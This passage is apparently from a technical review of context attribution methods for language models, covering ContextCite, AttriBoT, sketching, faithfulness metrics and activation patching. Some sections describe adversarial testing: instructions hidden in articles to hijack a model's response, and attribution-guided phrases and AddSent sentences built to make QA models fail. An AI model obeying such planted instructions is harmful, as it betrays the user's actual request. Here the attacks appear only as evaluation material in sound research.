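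The ContextCite paper tested its scores in two ways on question answering and news summaries, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One test deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. The other measured how well the scores ranked the effects of new random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and similarity between sentence and response. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

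Leave-one-out by definition finds the single sentence whose deletion does the most damage, so ContextCite can't beat it when only one sentence is deleted. ContextCite's advantage has to come from deleting several sentences, where redundant evidence and other interactions between sentences matter.

Kernel SHAP, an older method, also fits a linear surrogate but estimates Shapley values by giving the shortened passages unequal importance. A passage that keeps *m* of its *d* sentences gets the weight

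$$\pi(m) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{m}\, m\,(d-m)}$$

Under Shapley weighting, when the original passage has ten sentences, a version that keeps one of them counts 70 times as much as a version that keeps five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's equal weights were better at identifying influential sentences, especially when there were few runs. However, they measured how much the answer's probability fell after deleting the top-scoring sentences, which Shapley values are not designed to predict.

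The clearest accuracy figures come from a test in which the cause of the response was known. The researchers made the model ignore the user's request by hiding instructions in an article, then checked whether ContextCite scored the hidden text highest. It did so for 90 percent of 20 handwritten attacks and 85 percent of 22 computer-optimized ones on Phi-3-mini, and for 90 of 91 optimized attacks on Llama-3-8B. The paper's main text reports more than 95 percent for both kinds of attack, but that is true only of the optimized attacks, when the results for the two models are combined.

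One of the misses was arguably correct. Phi-3-mini had refused to summarize an article about the town of Tupper Lake, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to discuss that sentence even without the attack. In any case, a single instruction that takes over the response is easier to trace than ordinary evidence, which is often weaker or appears more than once.

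### What a low score can mean

In another example, Llama-3-8B read a long Wikipedia article and correctly answered that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party. The highest-scoring sentence in the article scored 0.04. Scores are on the logit scale, so adding that sentence would raise a probability of 0.900 to only 0.903.

The model may have answered from parametric memory without using the article, or the article may have mentioned Askin's party so often that no single mention mattered, as with the ten sufficient sentences above. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list both as reasons for low scores. Deleting the whole article would help distinguish them, because the answer's probability should fall sharply if the model was using the article.

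They describe two further problems. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the passage may get no score for the age, because the model can calculate it from the sentence it has just written. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco," removing the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. They suggest fitting the surrogate without a few of the random deletions, then checking its predictions on those before trusting its scores.

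The scores can also help improve answers. When Llama-3-8B answered again with only the highest-scoring sentences, its F1 rose on HotpotQA and Natural Questions. This is a little surprising, since these sentences had led to the original answers, including the wrong ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues infer that the model had sometimes found the right sentences but misread them because of the surrounding text. That fits the experiments with distracting documents, though answering a second time could change some answers anyway.

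### Making leave-one-out cheaper

With 32 runs, ContextCite takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the response, although the runs can happen in parallel. Leave-one-out takes even more on any passage longer than 31 sentences. AttriBoT uses three shortcuts to reduce the compute that leave-one-out needs.

The first speedup reuses earlier calculations. A decoder language model processes each part of a text using only what comes before it, so deleting the tenth sentence doesn't change the calculations for the first nine. Storing those results avoids about half of the arithmetic. In practice, this made scoring about 1.6 times faster and left the scores almost unchanged.

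The second shortcut deletes whole paragraphs before it deletes sentences. Given ten paragraphs, AttriBoT might score each one, keep the two with the highest scores, and then score only the sentences in those two. On HotpotQA, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. The shortcut could still miss redundant evidence. If sentences A and B were in different paragraphs, deleting either paragraph would change nothing, and the method might discard both.

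The third uses a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's response. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter one, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model still correlated at 0.88. The small model can also shortlist sentences for the large one. Of the sentences that stood out in the large model's scores, 85 percent were among the 8-billion-parameter model's top ten.

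Together, these shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times faster. Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT could match ContextCite's faithfulness with a small fraction of the compute on SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. But they measured faithfulness by agreement with the large model's leave-one-out scores. ContextCite estimates a different quantity, so in the example with A and B, its scores of 0.4 would count as mistakes under this measure.

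It is also risky to use a small model to test whether a large one answered from the passage or from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models gave remembered answers more often. A 1-billion-parameter model might need a sentence that the 70-billion-parameter model could answer without, and the small model's score would then overstate the large model's reliance on the passage.

### Estimating every deletion at once

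AttriBoT's shortcuts work well on the tested datasets, but there is no guaranteed limit on their error. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves such a limit for its own shortcuts, provided that the model meets a certain condition.

They give each token a downweight *w<sub>i</sub>*, which is 0 when the token is fully present and 1 when it is deleted. If *φ* is the quantity they measure, such as the log-probability of the response, a Taylor expansion gives its value after deleting token *i*:

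$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i} + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial w_i^2} + \dots$$

Here *e<sub>i</sub>* sets the downweight of token *i* to 1 and leaves the others at 0, and all derivatives are taken at the full prompt. One gradient calculation gives the first two terms for every token. The later terms matter because deleting a token is a large change, but computing them separately for each token would take as much computation as the original method.

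The algorithm uses random directions to estimate the second-order and higher-order terms for each token. It assigns a random complex number to every token and calculates how the gradient changes in the direction these numbers define. It multiplies each token's result by the conjugate of that token's number and averages over many directions, which cancels the contributions of the other tokens. This leaves the second-order term for every token, and similar products give the higher-order terms. The algorithm then individually deletes the tokens with the least certain estimates.

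For an error proportional to *ε*, the number of calls is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Up to an unspecified constant factor, the number of calls needed is about 15 for an *ε* of 0.1 and 215 for an *ε* of 0.01, and it does not grow with the length of the prompt. With a probability of 0.99, all the estimates are within the error limit at the same time. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run because it also calculates higher derivatives.

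The guarantee depends on stability, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. The combined size of the terms of order *r* must be at most *α*/4<sup>*r*</sup>, and the error is then at most *εα*. If *α* grew with prompt length, the guarantee would be weaker for long prompts. Liaw and colleagues found a decline consistent with stability in Llama-3.2-1B, but that is evidence from one small model. Stability also depends on how the downweights work. They fade out other tokens' attention to a token, which may not have quite the same effect as removing the word from the prompt.

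The method needs the network's weights, so customers of a commercial service can't use it. It also has the main weakness of leave-one-out, since even a perfect estimate would give sentences A and B a score of zero.

### Models that return only text

Some commercial services return a response but not the probability of any other text. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a separate small model to score the sentences of a prompt for these services.

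The method starts with prompts and responses collected from the commercial model. A scoring network learns to assign each prompt-response pair a number, called its energy, that is low when the two belong together and high when they are mismatched. Some mismatched pairs combine parts of different prompts and responses. A second network, the interpreter, then learns to select the prompt sentences that fit a given response sentence. Its training rewards low energy for the selected sentences, high energy for the rest, and a short selection.

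Training the interpreter takes 20,000 queries to the commercial model, and scoring a new prompt then takes none. Rezaee and colleagues adapted LIME, an older surrogate method, to work from generated text alone, using up to 1,000 queries per prompt. At that maximum, their version would use 20,000 queries after 20 prompts. A method that needed only 32 queries per prompt, as ContextCite does when it has access to probabilities, would reach that total after 625 prompts.

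The savings come with less accurate selections. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B write short biographies from lists of facts, then compared the results when the prompt contained only the selected facts with the results when it contained only the others. The adapted LIME did better on all three measures for both models. A simple program that matched the words of the facts to those of the biography also did better on two of the three.

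A deeper problem is that the interpreter learns which sentences usually go with which responses. If a passage states that Tesla moved to Prague, that sentence matches the answer "Prague" even when the model answers from memory. Rezaee and colleagues describe the method as observational rather than causal. They did not test it on questions about a passage, where the distinction matters most.

### From ignored words to successful attacks

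Attribution scores can also help researchers choose edits. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues used integrated gradients to find which question words a model relied on, then wrote new questions to exploit what they found. Their baseline was an empty question with the image, table or passage unchanged, so only the question words received attribution scores.

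Their first model answered questions about images. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", it correctly answered "very", and only a few words of the question, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores. It also answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking. Across the dataset, replacing the subject of a question with an unrelated noun such as "tweet" or "childhood" left 75.6 percent of the originally correct answers unchanged.

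Deleting every word except "color" from all the questions left the model with more than half of its original accuracy. The paper emphasizes this result, but the model kept 44.3 percent of its accuracy with no question at all, so most of the remaining accuracy came from the image and the most common answers.

The researchers then built phrases from high-scoring generic words and put them in front of the questions. The model's accuracy was originally 61.1 percent.

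| Phrase with high-scoring words | Accuracy | Phrase with low-scoring words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% | "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% | "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% | "answer this" | 55.7% |
| Any of these three | 19.0% | Any of these three | 46.9% |

The 19 percent counts a question as lost if any of the three phrases on the left made the model fail. The phrases on the right are a fair comparison because they also give the model three chances to fail on each question. They lowered its accuracy by 14 points, while the phrases on the left, built from high-scoring words, lowered it by 42. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) used the same approach on another image model, where adding the word "many" changed an answer from "yellow" to "1".

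The second model, Neural Programmer, answers questions about tables by choosing a short series of operations, such as selecting a row and printing a cell. Four phrases built from words that trigger particular operations lowered its accuracy from 33.5 to 3.3 percent. Just two of them lowered it to 5.6 percent, while two polite phrases with low scores, "please answer" and "do you know", lowered it to 27.1 percent.

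The scores also showed that the model got some answers right by luck. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the word "gold" triggered an operation that picks the first row. The answer was right because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals. When the researchers tested the model on rearranged tables, its accuracy fell to 23 percent.

The third model was the passage reader QANet. Mudrakarta and colleagues took 1,000 AddSent examples that QANet had answered correctly without the added sentence. With the sentence added, it answered 508 of them incorrectly. When the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, QANet still answered correctly in 63 percent of examples, compared with 40 percent of the rest. These rates imply groups of about 400 and 600 examples.

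For example, "Australia" had a high score in a question about where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product. Adding a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not lead the model to a wrong answer, but adding a version that kept "Australia" did. By contrast, "Super" had a low score in a question about whom Kubiak replaced after Super Bowl XXIV, and adding a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" led the model to a wrong answer.

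The difference between 63 and 40 percent shows that the scores help predict which attacks will work, but may not show that the scores identify the words the model used. An added sentence that lacks an important noun also tends to share fewer words with the question, and Jia and Liang had already linked shared words to successful attacks. A better comparison would hold the number of missing words constant and vary only whether they had high or low scores. The rewritten attacks have a similar weakness, because in three of the five that the paper prints, including the one about Australia, the researchers also moved the added sentence to the start of the passage. In the clearest example, which changes a single word, the model was asked who was Count of Melfi. "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not fool it, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" did.

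## Checking whether the scores describe the model

An attribution score can seem reasonable to people without accurately describing the model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) calls an explanation plausible if people agree with it and faithful if the highlighted text influenced the model's answer. Suppose a model answers "Prague" from memory and an attribution method highlights the sentence about Tesla's uncles. The highlight is plausible because a person would have used that sentence, but it isn't faithful because the model didn't.

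### Agreement with human readers

In *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021) compared integrated gradients with human judgement on SQuAD. They tested BERT, BiDAF, QANet and DCN, another reading network from 2016. For each question, they ranked the passage words by score and blanked them from the top until the model gave a wrong answer, then took the blanked words as the model's extracted evidence. For 500 questions, annotators marked the words they considered most important for reaching the answer, and were told not to mark only the answer itself.

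In the table, precision is the percentage of extracted words that people had marked, and recall is the percentage of marked words that the method extracted. The share of the passage blanked was measured on the whole development set.

| Model | Passage blanked | Precision | Recall | Precision, answer words excluded | Recall, answer words excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7.2% | 94.9 | 17.5 | 22.8 | 5.1 |
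| BiDAF | 16.1% | 85.8 | 19.8 | 29.4 | 8.7 |
| QANet | 16.5% | 83.1 | 19.6 | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| DCN | 21.5% | 65.1 | 26.9 | 22.7 | 14.4 |

Most of the agreement comes from the answer words. Precision falls by 42 to 72 points without them, although the paper's text gives the drop as roughly 10 to 20 percent. For a question asking what Marie Curie was the first female recipient of, BERT's extracted evidence was just "Nobel Prize". A span model has to select the answer words, so its failure when they are blank is expected and doesn't show how it found them.

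The low recall is even harder to interpret. The procedure stops at the first wrong answer, while the annotators marked everything they thought important, so a model that used every marked word could still fail after losing two of them. Ramnath and colleagues suggest that DCN has the highest recall because it matches the question to the passage more simply. But DCN also lost three times as much of the passage as BERT before it failed, and a longer list of removed words tends to contain more of the marked ones.

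If we knew the scores were faithful, their disagreement with people would be evidence that the model reads differently from people. Otherwise, the disagreement could come from either the model or the scoring method.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues test faithfulness by running the model on edited passages. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives its original answer when given the full passage *x*, and let *r* be the text that an explanation selects.

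$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the selected text is removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected text is kept, so a low value is good despite the name.

The two Tesla sentences from the discussion of Shapley values are a small example. The model gives "Prague" a probability of 0.9 with the full passage and 0.1 when the evidence is inadequate. The other sentences in the passage have no effect.

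| Situation | Selected text | Without it | With only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sentence is enough | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Either sentence is enough | A and B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both sentences are necessary | A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If either of two sentences is enough for the model to reach its answer, an explanation that names only sentence A passes the sufficiency test, but its comprehensiveness is 0 because it leaves out the other sentence. If the model needs both sentences, the same explanation has high comprehensiveness but fails on sufficiency. An explanation therefore needs to do well on both measures.

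DeYoung and colleagues found that plausible scores can do badly on these tests. On MultiRC, a set of questions that need several sentences to answer, attention weights agreed with human marks slightly better than LIME did (0.244 to 0.208, where higher is better). But deleting the words with the highest attention weights had little effect on the model's predictions. Comprehensiveness was only 0.036 for attention weights, compared with 0.213 for LIME and 0.029 for a random ordering of the words. The comparison favors LIME somewhat, because LIME fits its scores to the results of deletions and comprehensiveness is also measured by deletion.

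Researchers still use deletion tests on newer models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), for example, uses them to evaluate its scores on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B.

### Passages unlike the training data

These two measures have the same weakness as other methods that delete text at test time, because a drop can reflect the model's unfamiliarity with the altered text as well as the lost evidence.

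Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, credit this objection to Hooker and colleagues but think it needs a better argument. They point out that, for one particular trained model, removing the words clearly caused the prediction to change. They argue instead that nothing in the training data determined how the model should respond to an input with words removed, so its response depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers that training started from.

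Their example is a BERT model that learns from a dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. An experimenter measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol. Every score then depends on the model's prediction for a lone mask, an input that never appeared in the training data. Another training run could give a different prediction for the mask, and so different scores for every word, even if the model learned the same things about the words.

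Hase and colleagues propose training the model on inputs with deletions. For every training example, they add a copy that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words and has the same correct answer. Across six classification datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete inputs by only 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on inputs with deletions by up to 22.9 points. The method of deletion also made little difference after this training, whereas in an ordinary RoBERTa model, cutting words out of the text lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than hiding them from the attention mechanism.

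Retraining also lowered the comprehensiveness scores, given here in percentage points. The search method looks directly for the set of words whose deletion does the most damage.

| Dataset and method | Ordinary model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| BoolQ, search | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| MultiRC, LIME | 39.8 | 28.6 |
| MultiRC, search | 40.0 | 27.0 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the ordinary models' scores, because it is easy to find a strange input that sends a model's confidence to 0 or 1. Another possible explanation is that the retrained models really do depend less on the passage. The shortened copies used in training are still labeled with the correct answer even when the deletion has removed the evidence for it, so the training rewards the model for answering from whatever is left. Longpre and colleagues' T5 learned to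 rely on memory when its training passages lacked the answer, and something similar may have happened here.

Either way, the explanation now describes a different model. That is fine for a developer who plans to use the retrained model from the start, but it doesn't help someone who wants to explain an answer from a commercial model already in use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that requires both that the scores predict the effects of edits and that the model's training covered edits of that kind.

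The objection should matter less for removing whole sentences than for removing single words. A passage with one sentence missing usually still reads like ordinary prose, which is common in a language model's training data, unlike a passage reduced to 5 percent of its words. ContextCite removes about half the sentences at a time, so its shortened passages fall somewhere between.

### Predicting answers to edited passages

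Experimenters can avoid strange inputs by testing the scores on passages that someone might write. In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) computed scores on an original passage and used them to predict how the model would answer edited versions.

One HotpotQA question asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in both descriptions, which suggested that the model had compared them. But when Ye and colleagues changed either or both words to "romance", the model still answered yes.

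They used RoBERTa models and three kinds of edit:

- For 50 yes/no questions from HotpotQA, they swapped the properties being compared, such as two people's nationalities, and recorded whether the model ever changed its answer.
- For 50 two-step questions from HotpotQA, they wrote two new sentences that each fitted only the main part of the question. A question about the government position of a particular woman got a sentence about Hillary Clinton, for instance, and the model switched to her position.
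- For 276 SQuAD questions, they used the existing AddSent sentences and recorded whether the model resisted all of them.

For each kind, they decided which words should matter, combined those words' scores into one number, and predicted the model's behavior based on whether that number passed a threshold. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Basis for the prediction | Yes/no | Two-step | AddSent |
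|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence in its original answer | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

Ye and colleagues' own method, layer-wise attention attribution, applies a procedure like integrated gradients to the attention links between words, one layer at a time. It therefore scores pairs of words instead of single words. This may be why it does so well on the yes/no questions, where the answer depends on a relation between words.

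These percentages are too optimistic, because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to give the highest accuracy on the same examples they were predicting. They also report a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, on which 50 means chance. The confidence baseline scored 49.8 on this measure for the yes/no questions, so it ranked the examples no better than chance, yet its best threshold still gave 64.0 percent accuracy. The 72 percent for integrated gradients is therefore less impressive than it looks. On the threshold-free measure, integrated gradients scored 75.2 and the layer-wise method 87.9, so both do help predict how the model will behave.

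A wrong prediction doesn't always mean the scores are wrong, since Ye and colleagues' rule for combining them could be at fault. But some behavior seems impossible to predict with any of these methods. Changing the order of the paragraphs often changed the model's answer, and none of the scores could indicate this, perhaps because they are assigned to words rather than positions.

### Stating in advance what should matter

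People can easily find an explanation that fits a set of highlighted words after seeing them. In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) avoid this by first setting out the steps a competent reader would take and the words each step requires.

The study covered two skills, comparison and coreference. A comparison question might ask whether *Blind Shaft* (2003) or *The Mask of Fu Manchu* (1932) came out earlier, and the important word is "earlier". A coreference question requires working out whom a word like "he" refers to, and the important words are those in the passage that refer to the right person.

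Each question had an edited version with a different answer. For comparison questions, the edit replaced "earlier" with "later" or made a similar swap. For coreference questions, 100 handwritten edits inserted a new person who fits the question. The test used five fine-tuned models of the BERT family. A question counted as aligned if the model got both versions exactly right and the important words had significantly higher scores than other words.

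In the table, edited F1 is the score on the edited questions, and the other figures are percentages of aligned questions. Occlusion masks one word at a time and records the effect.

| Model | Comparison, edited F1 | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Coreference, edited F1 | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 98.9 | 33.8 | 67.0 | 70.7 | 33.3 | 69.7 |
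| BERT-large | 93.1 | 34.1 | 65.9 | 50.8 | 12.5 | 58.3 |
| BERT-base | 91.8 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 39.2 | 21.4 | 42.9 |
| BERT-medium | 96.5 | 82.2 | 42.0 | 35.8 | 81.8 | 36.4 |
| BERT-small | 45.3 | 86.3 | 16.3 | 29.4 | 83.3 | 33.3 |

BERT-small ranks first among the models at attending to the important words when scored by integrated gradients, but last when scored by occlusion. It also fails most of the edited questions, which makes its 86.3 percent figure hard to trust.

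Ray Choudhury and colleagues consider two explanations. Integrated gradients may be unreliable here, or the scores may be faithful and BERT-small may rely too heavily on a few common words. BERT-small got 87 percent of the original questions with "earlier", "first" or "older" exactly right, but only 28 percent of the others. A model could give "earlier" a lot of weight because it has learned a habit tied to that word, without having learned to compare dates.

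The coreference figures for the smaller models also rest on very few questions. With an F1 of 29.4, BERT-small answered at most 29 of the 100 edited questions exactly right, so the 83.3 percent must be a share of those.

The edited answers are better evidence than either set of scores, and they suggest that most of the models could handle the comparison questions. But when Ray Choudhury and colleagues used comparative words that were absent from the training data, RoBERTa-large's F1 fell from 98.9 to 77.2 and BERT-base's from 91.8 to 58.1. Guessing between the two names would be right about half the time.

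### Teaching the model the facts in the passage

None of these tests varies what the model remembers. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares the scores before and after a model is taught some of the relevant facts.

They built 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with a document made of six segments. Three segments are from a collection of texts they used to fine-tune the model, and three are from a collection they held back. GPT-4o chose the segments for relevance and joined them into continuous prose. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B's accuracy without any document rose from 42.2 to 76.6 percent, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 53.8 to 96.8 percent.

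Trinh and colleagues first measure the quality of the scores on the model before fine-tuning, using accuracy instead of the probability of a response. They run the model with no document, with the full document, with only the *k* highest-scoring segments (top), and with everything except those segments (rest).

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}} \qquad \text{removal impact} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{rest}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}$$

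Suppose a model gets 40 percent right without the document and 60 percent with it. If it gets 50 percent with the top segment alone, that segment's utility is 10/20, or 0.5. If it gets 56 percent with the document minus that segment, the segment's removal impact is 4/20, or 0.2. Utility and removal impact closely resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, except that high values are good for both of these measures.

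They then compare how a method ranks the six segments before and after fine-tuning. Their measure of agreement gives half its weight to whether the top segment is the same, a quarter to the overlap between the top two, and so on. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B with *k* = 1. TokenShapley compares the network's internal vectors for the response and the document. TracLLM repeatedly halves the document and keeps the most influential parts.

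| Method | Utility | Removal impact | Agreement of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| AttriBoT | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| TracLLM | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

An agreement of 0.36 to 0.43 is close to chance, because two random orders of six segments would score about 0.31 to 0.33. Across all three models, including Qwen3-32B, the values ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend on what the model knows as well as on the document.

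That is probably true, but low agreement between the rankings doesn't establish it. If several segments have similar scores, small changes could reorder them for reasons unrelated to the facts learned. Fine-tuning a second copy on unrelated text would show how much the rankings change without learning those facts, but Trinh and colleagues report no such control. The shift in the scores is better evidence. After fine-tuning, scores fell for the three methods that use the probability of the response, as they should if the model needed the document less, while TokenShapley's scores hardly changed.

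The utility and impact figures for Llama also seem to rest on little data. For *k* from 1 to 3, all the values for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth, allowing for rounding. This would happen if the model answered only eight more questions correctly with the full document than without it. A single question would then change a value by 0.125.

### Separating memory from the document

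Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify which segments came from the fine-tuning texts. They kept only questions that the fine-tuned model, but not the original model, answered correctly without the document. The scoring methods don't label sources, so the researchers had to add rules for labeling them.

For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a segment counted as new information if it had at least an average share of the positive scores, and as already learned otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule also used *p*, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the model could produce the response without the document. A segment counted as new if *s*, its score divided by the highest score, was positive and at least *p*(1 − *s*). When *p* was 0.9, a segment needed at least about 47 percent of the highest score to count as new.

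All four methods scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The best result was 52 percent, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B. Changing the cutoffs did not help on the two 8-billion-parameter models.

The test's design made this result almost inevitable. The fine-tuned model could answer every selected question without the document, so it needed neither the familiar segments nor the new ones. Scores that correctly measure the effect of removing a segment could be near zero for all six, and a rule that sorts such scores would be sorting mostly noise. The labels also describe where each text came from, not whether the model used it. A new segment that contributes nothing to the answer should get a low score, but the rule would then label it as already learned, and the test would count that as a mistake.

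### A supporting sentence that scores zero

Suppose a model gives "Prague" a probability of 0.9 whether or not the passage includes the sentence about Tesla's uncles. Leave-one-out gives that sentence a score of zero, although it is the only one in the passage that supports the answer.

Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure because they think a segment that supports a correct answer should score high whether or not the model has also learned the fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues disagree. When a model answers from what it learned in training, they want the scores to show this by crediting no part of the passage.

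The disagreement arises because a passage can support a response without causing it. The zero is correct as a measure of cause, and is wrong only if someone reads it as a measure of support. Trinh and colleagues give an example where this misreading could do harm. A programmer asks whether a command works in an old version of pandas, a software library, and the documentation confirms that it does. If the model could have answered correctly without the documentation, that passage may score near zero, and a system that discards low-scoring text would remove the evidence the programmer needs to check the answer.

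The same choice between cause and support arises when a model lists its own sources. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), models end each answer by stating which of the supplied texts influenced it. Leaving out an influential text counts as an omission, and listing a text that had no influence counts as a false attribution. If influence means changing the answer, citing the sentence about the uncles would be a false attribution, even though many users would find the citation helpful.

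A score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignored the sentence, either. The sentence and the model's memory may each be enough to produce the answer, like sentences A and B. An experimenter can delete both A and B, but deleting text from the prompt doesn't remove what the model remembers. Rezaee and colleagues had this problem when they removed the supporting facts from prompts for short biographies, because the models could still write plausible text from memory.

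A substitution test can distinguish these cases better than deletion. If the model switches to "Vienna" when the sentence is changed to say "Vienna", it used the sentence, even though it could have answered without it. If it still answers "Prague", the sentence probably had little influence, and the score of zero is accurate.

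## Tracing the use of the passage inside the network

An experimenter with access to the network can edit its activations, the vectors it computes at each layer and word position. Such edits can weaken either the model's recall or its copying from the passage, without changing the passage itself or what the model remembers. They can also help locate the layers where the remembered answer competes with the answer from the passage.

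This requires access to the network's weights. All the editing experiments below used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and most used models with 1 to 9 billion, so the results may not hold for large commercial models. An edited activation can also be unlike anything the network would compute by itself, a problem that deleting words from the text also causes.

### Reading, scaling and exchanging activations

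In a transformer, each word position has a vector that every layer updates by addition:

$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here *a* is the update from the attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and *m* is the update from the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the output layer turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary.

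The logit lens applies the output layer early.

1. Run the model on a prompt.
2. Take the vector at the final position after each layer.
3. Pass it through the output layer as if the network ended there.
4. Compare the probabilities of the passage's answer and the remembered answer.

Fouilhé and colleagues did this for 500 capital-city prompts per condition. In every model family, a clear gap between the two cities appeared only in the second half of the network. The earlier layers may still contribute to the choice, in a form that the output layer can't decode.

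Scaling a head means multiplying its output by a number *α* and running the rest of the network on the result. An *α* of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head, and a negative value reverses its effect. The experimenter compares the probability of an answer with and without the scaling.

Exchanging activations, also called activation patching, uses two prompts that differ in one respect.

1. Run the source prompt and save an activation.
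2. Run the target prompt up to the same layer and position.
3. Replace the activation there with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the answer moves toward the source prompt's answer.

The inserted values are ones that the network produced by itself, which makes an exchange a milder edit than removing or reversing a head.

### One head and the world's capitals

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for attention heads that determine whether a model answers Warsaw or London when the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London. They applied the output layer to each head's update separately and took the difference between the resulting logits for Warsaw and London. A few of Pythia-1.4B's 384 heads consistently gave one city a higher logit than the other.

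The most effective edit multiplied the output of a single head, head 7 in layer 15, by −0.7. Across all 62,992 prompts, passage answers rose from 26 to 86.2 percent (the abstract says 88), and remembered answers fell from 43 to 4 percent. Answers that contained neither city fell from about 31 to 10 percent, which accounts for roughly a third of the gain in passage answers.

A factor of −0.7 reverses the head's effect rather than just removing it, so a push toward Warsaw becomes a push away from it. The experiment therefore shows that the head can control the answer, but the unedited model may depend on the head much less than these numbers suggest.

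Amplifying the same head gave only weak control in the other direction, raising remembered answers from 43 to 50 percent. The head also seems specific to geography. Many of the words its weights most strongly promote are geographic, and the edit failed on CounterFact, a collection of facts from many domains, where it made both passage answers and remembered answers less common.

### Memory heads and context heads

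In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced which words the final position draws on in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by blocking that position's attention to one part of the prompt at a time, a few layers at once. The question mattered in the earlier layers, and the words of the false statement mattered in the later ones.

When the prompt contained a false statement such as "The capital of France is Rome" and the model still answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable. But blocking attention to "France" in that statement made "Paris" less probable. The model was apparently using the country's name in the passage to recall the true capital, so attention to a sentence is poor evidence that the model treats the sentence as true.

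To find the heads responsible, Jin and colleagues used a strict form of activation exchange called path patching.

1. Run the prompt with the false statement and save the output of every head.
2. Replace "Rome" with a symbol for an unknown word, run the model again, and save the outputs again.
3. Run the original prompt with every head fixed at its output from step 1, except one head, which gets its output from step 2.

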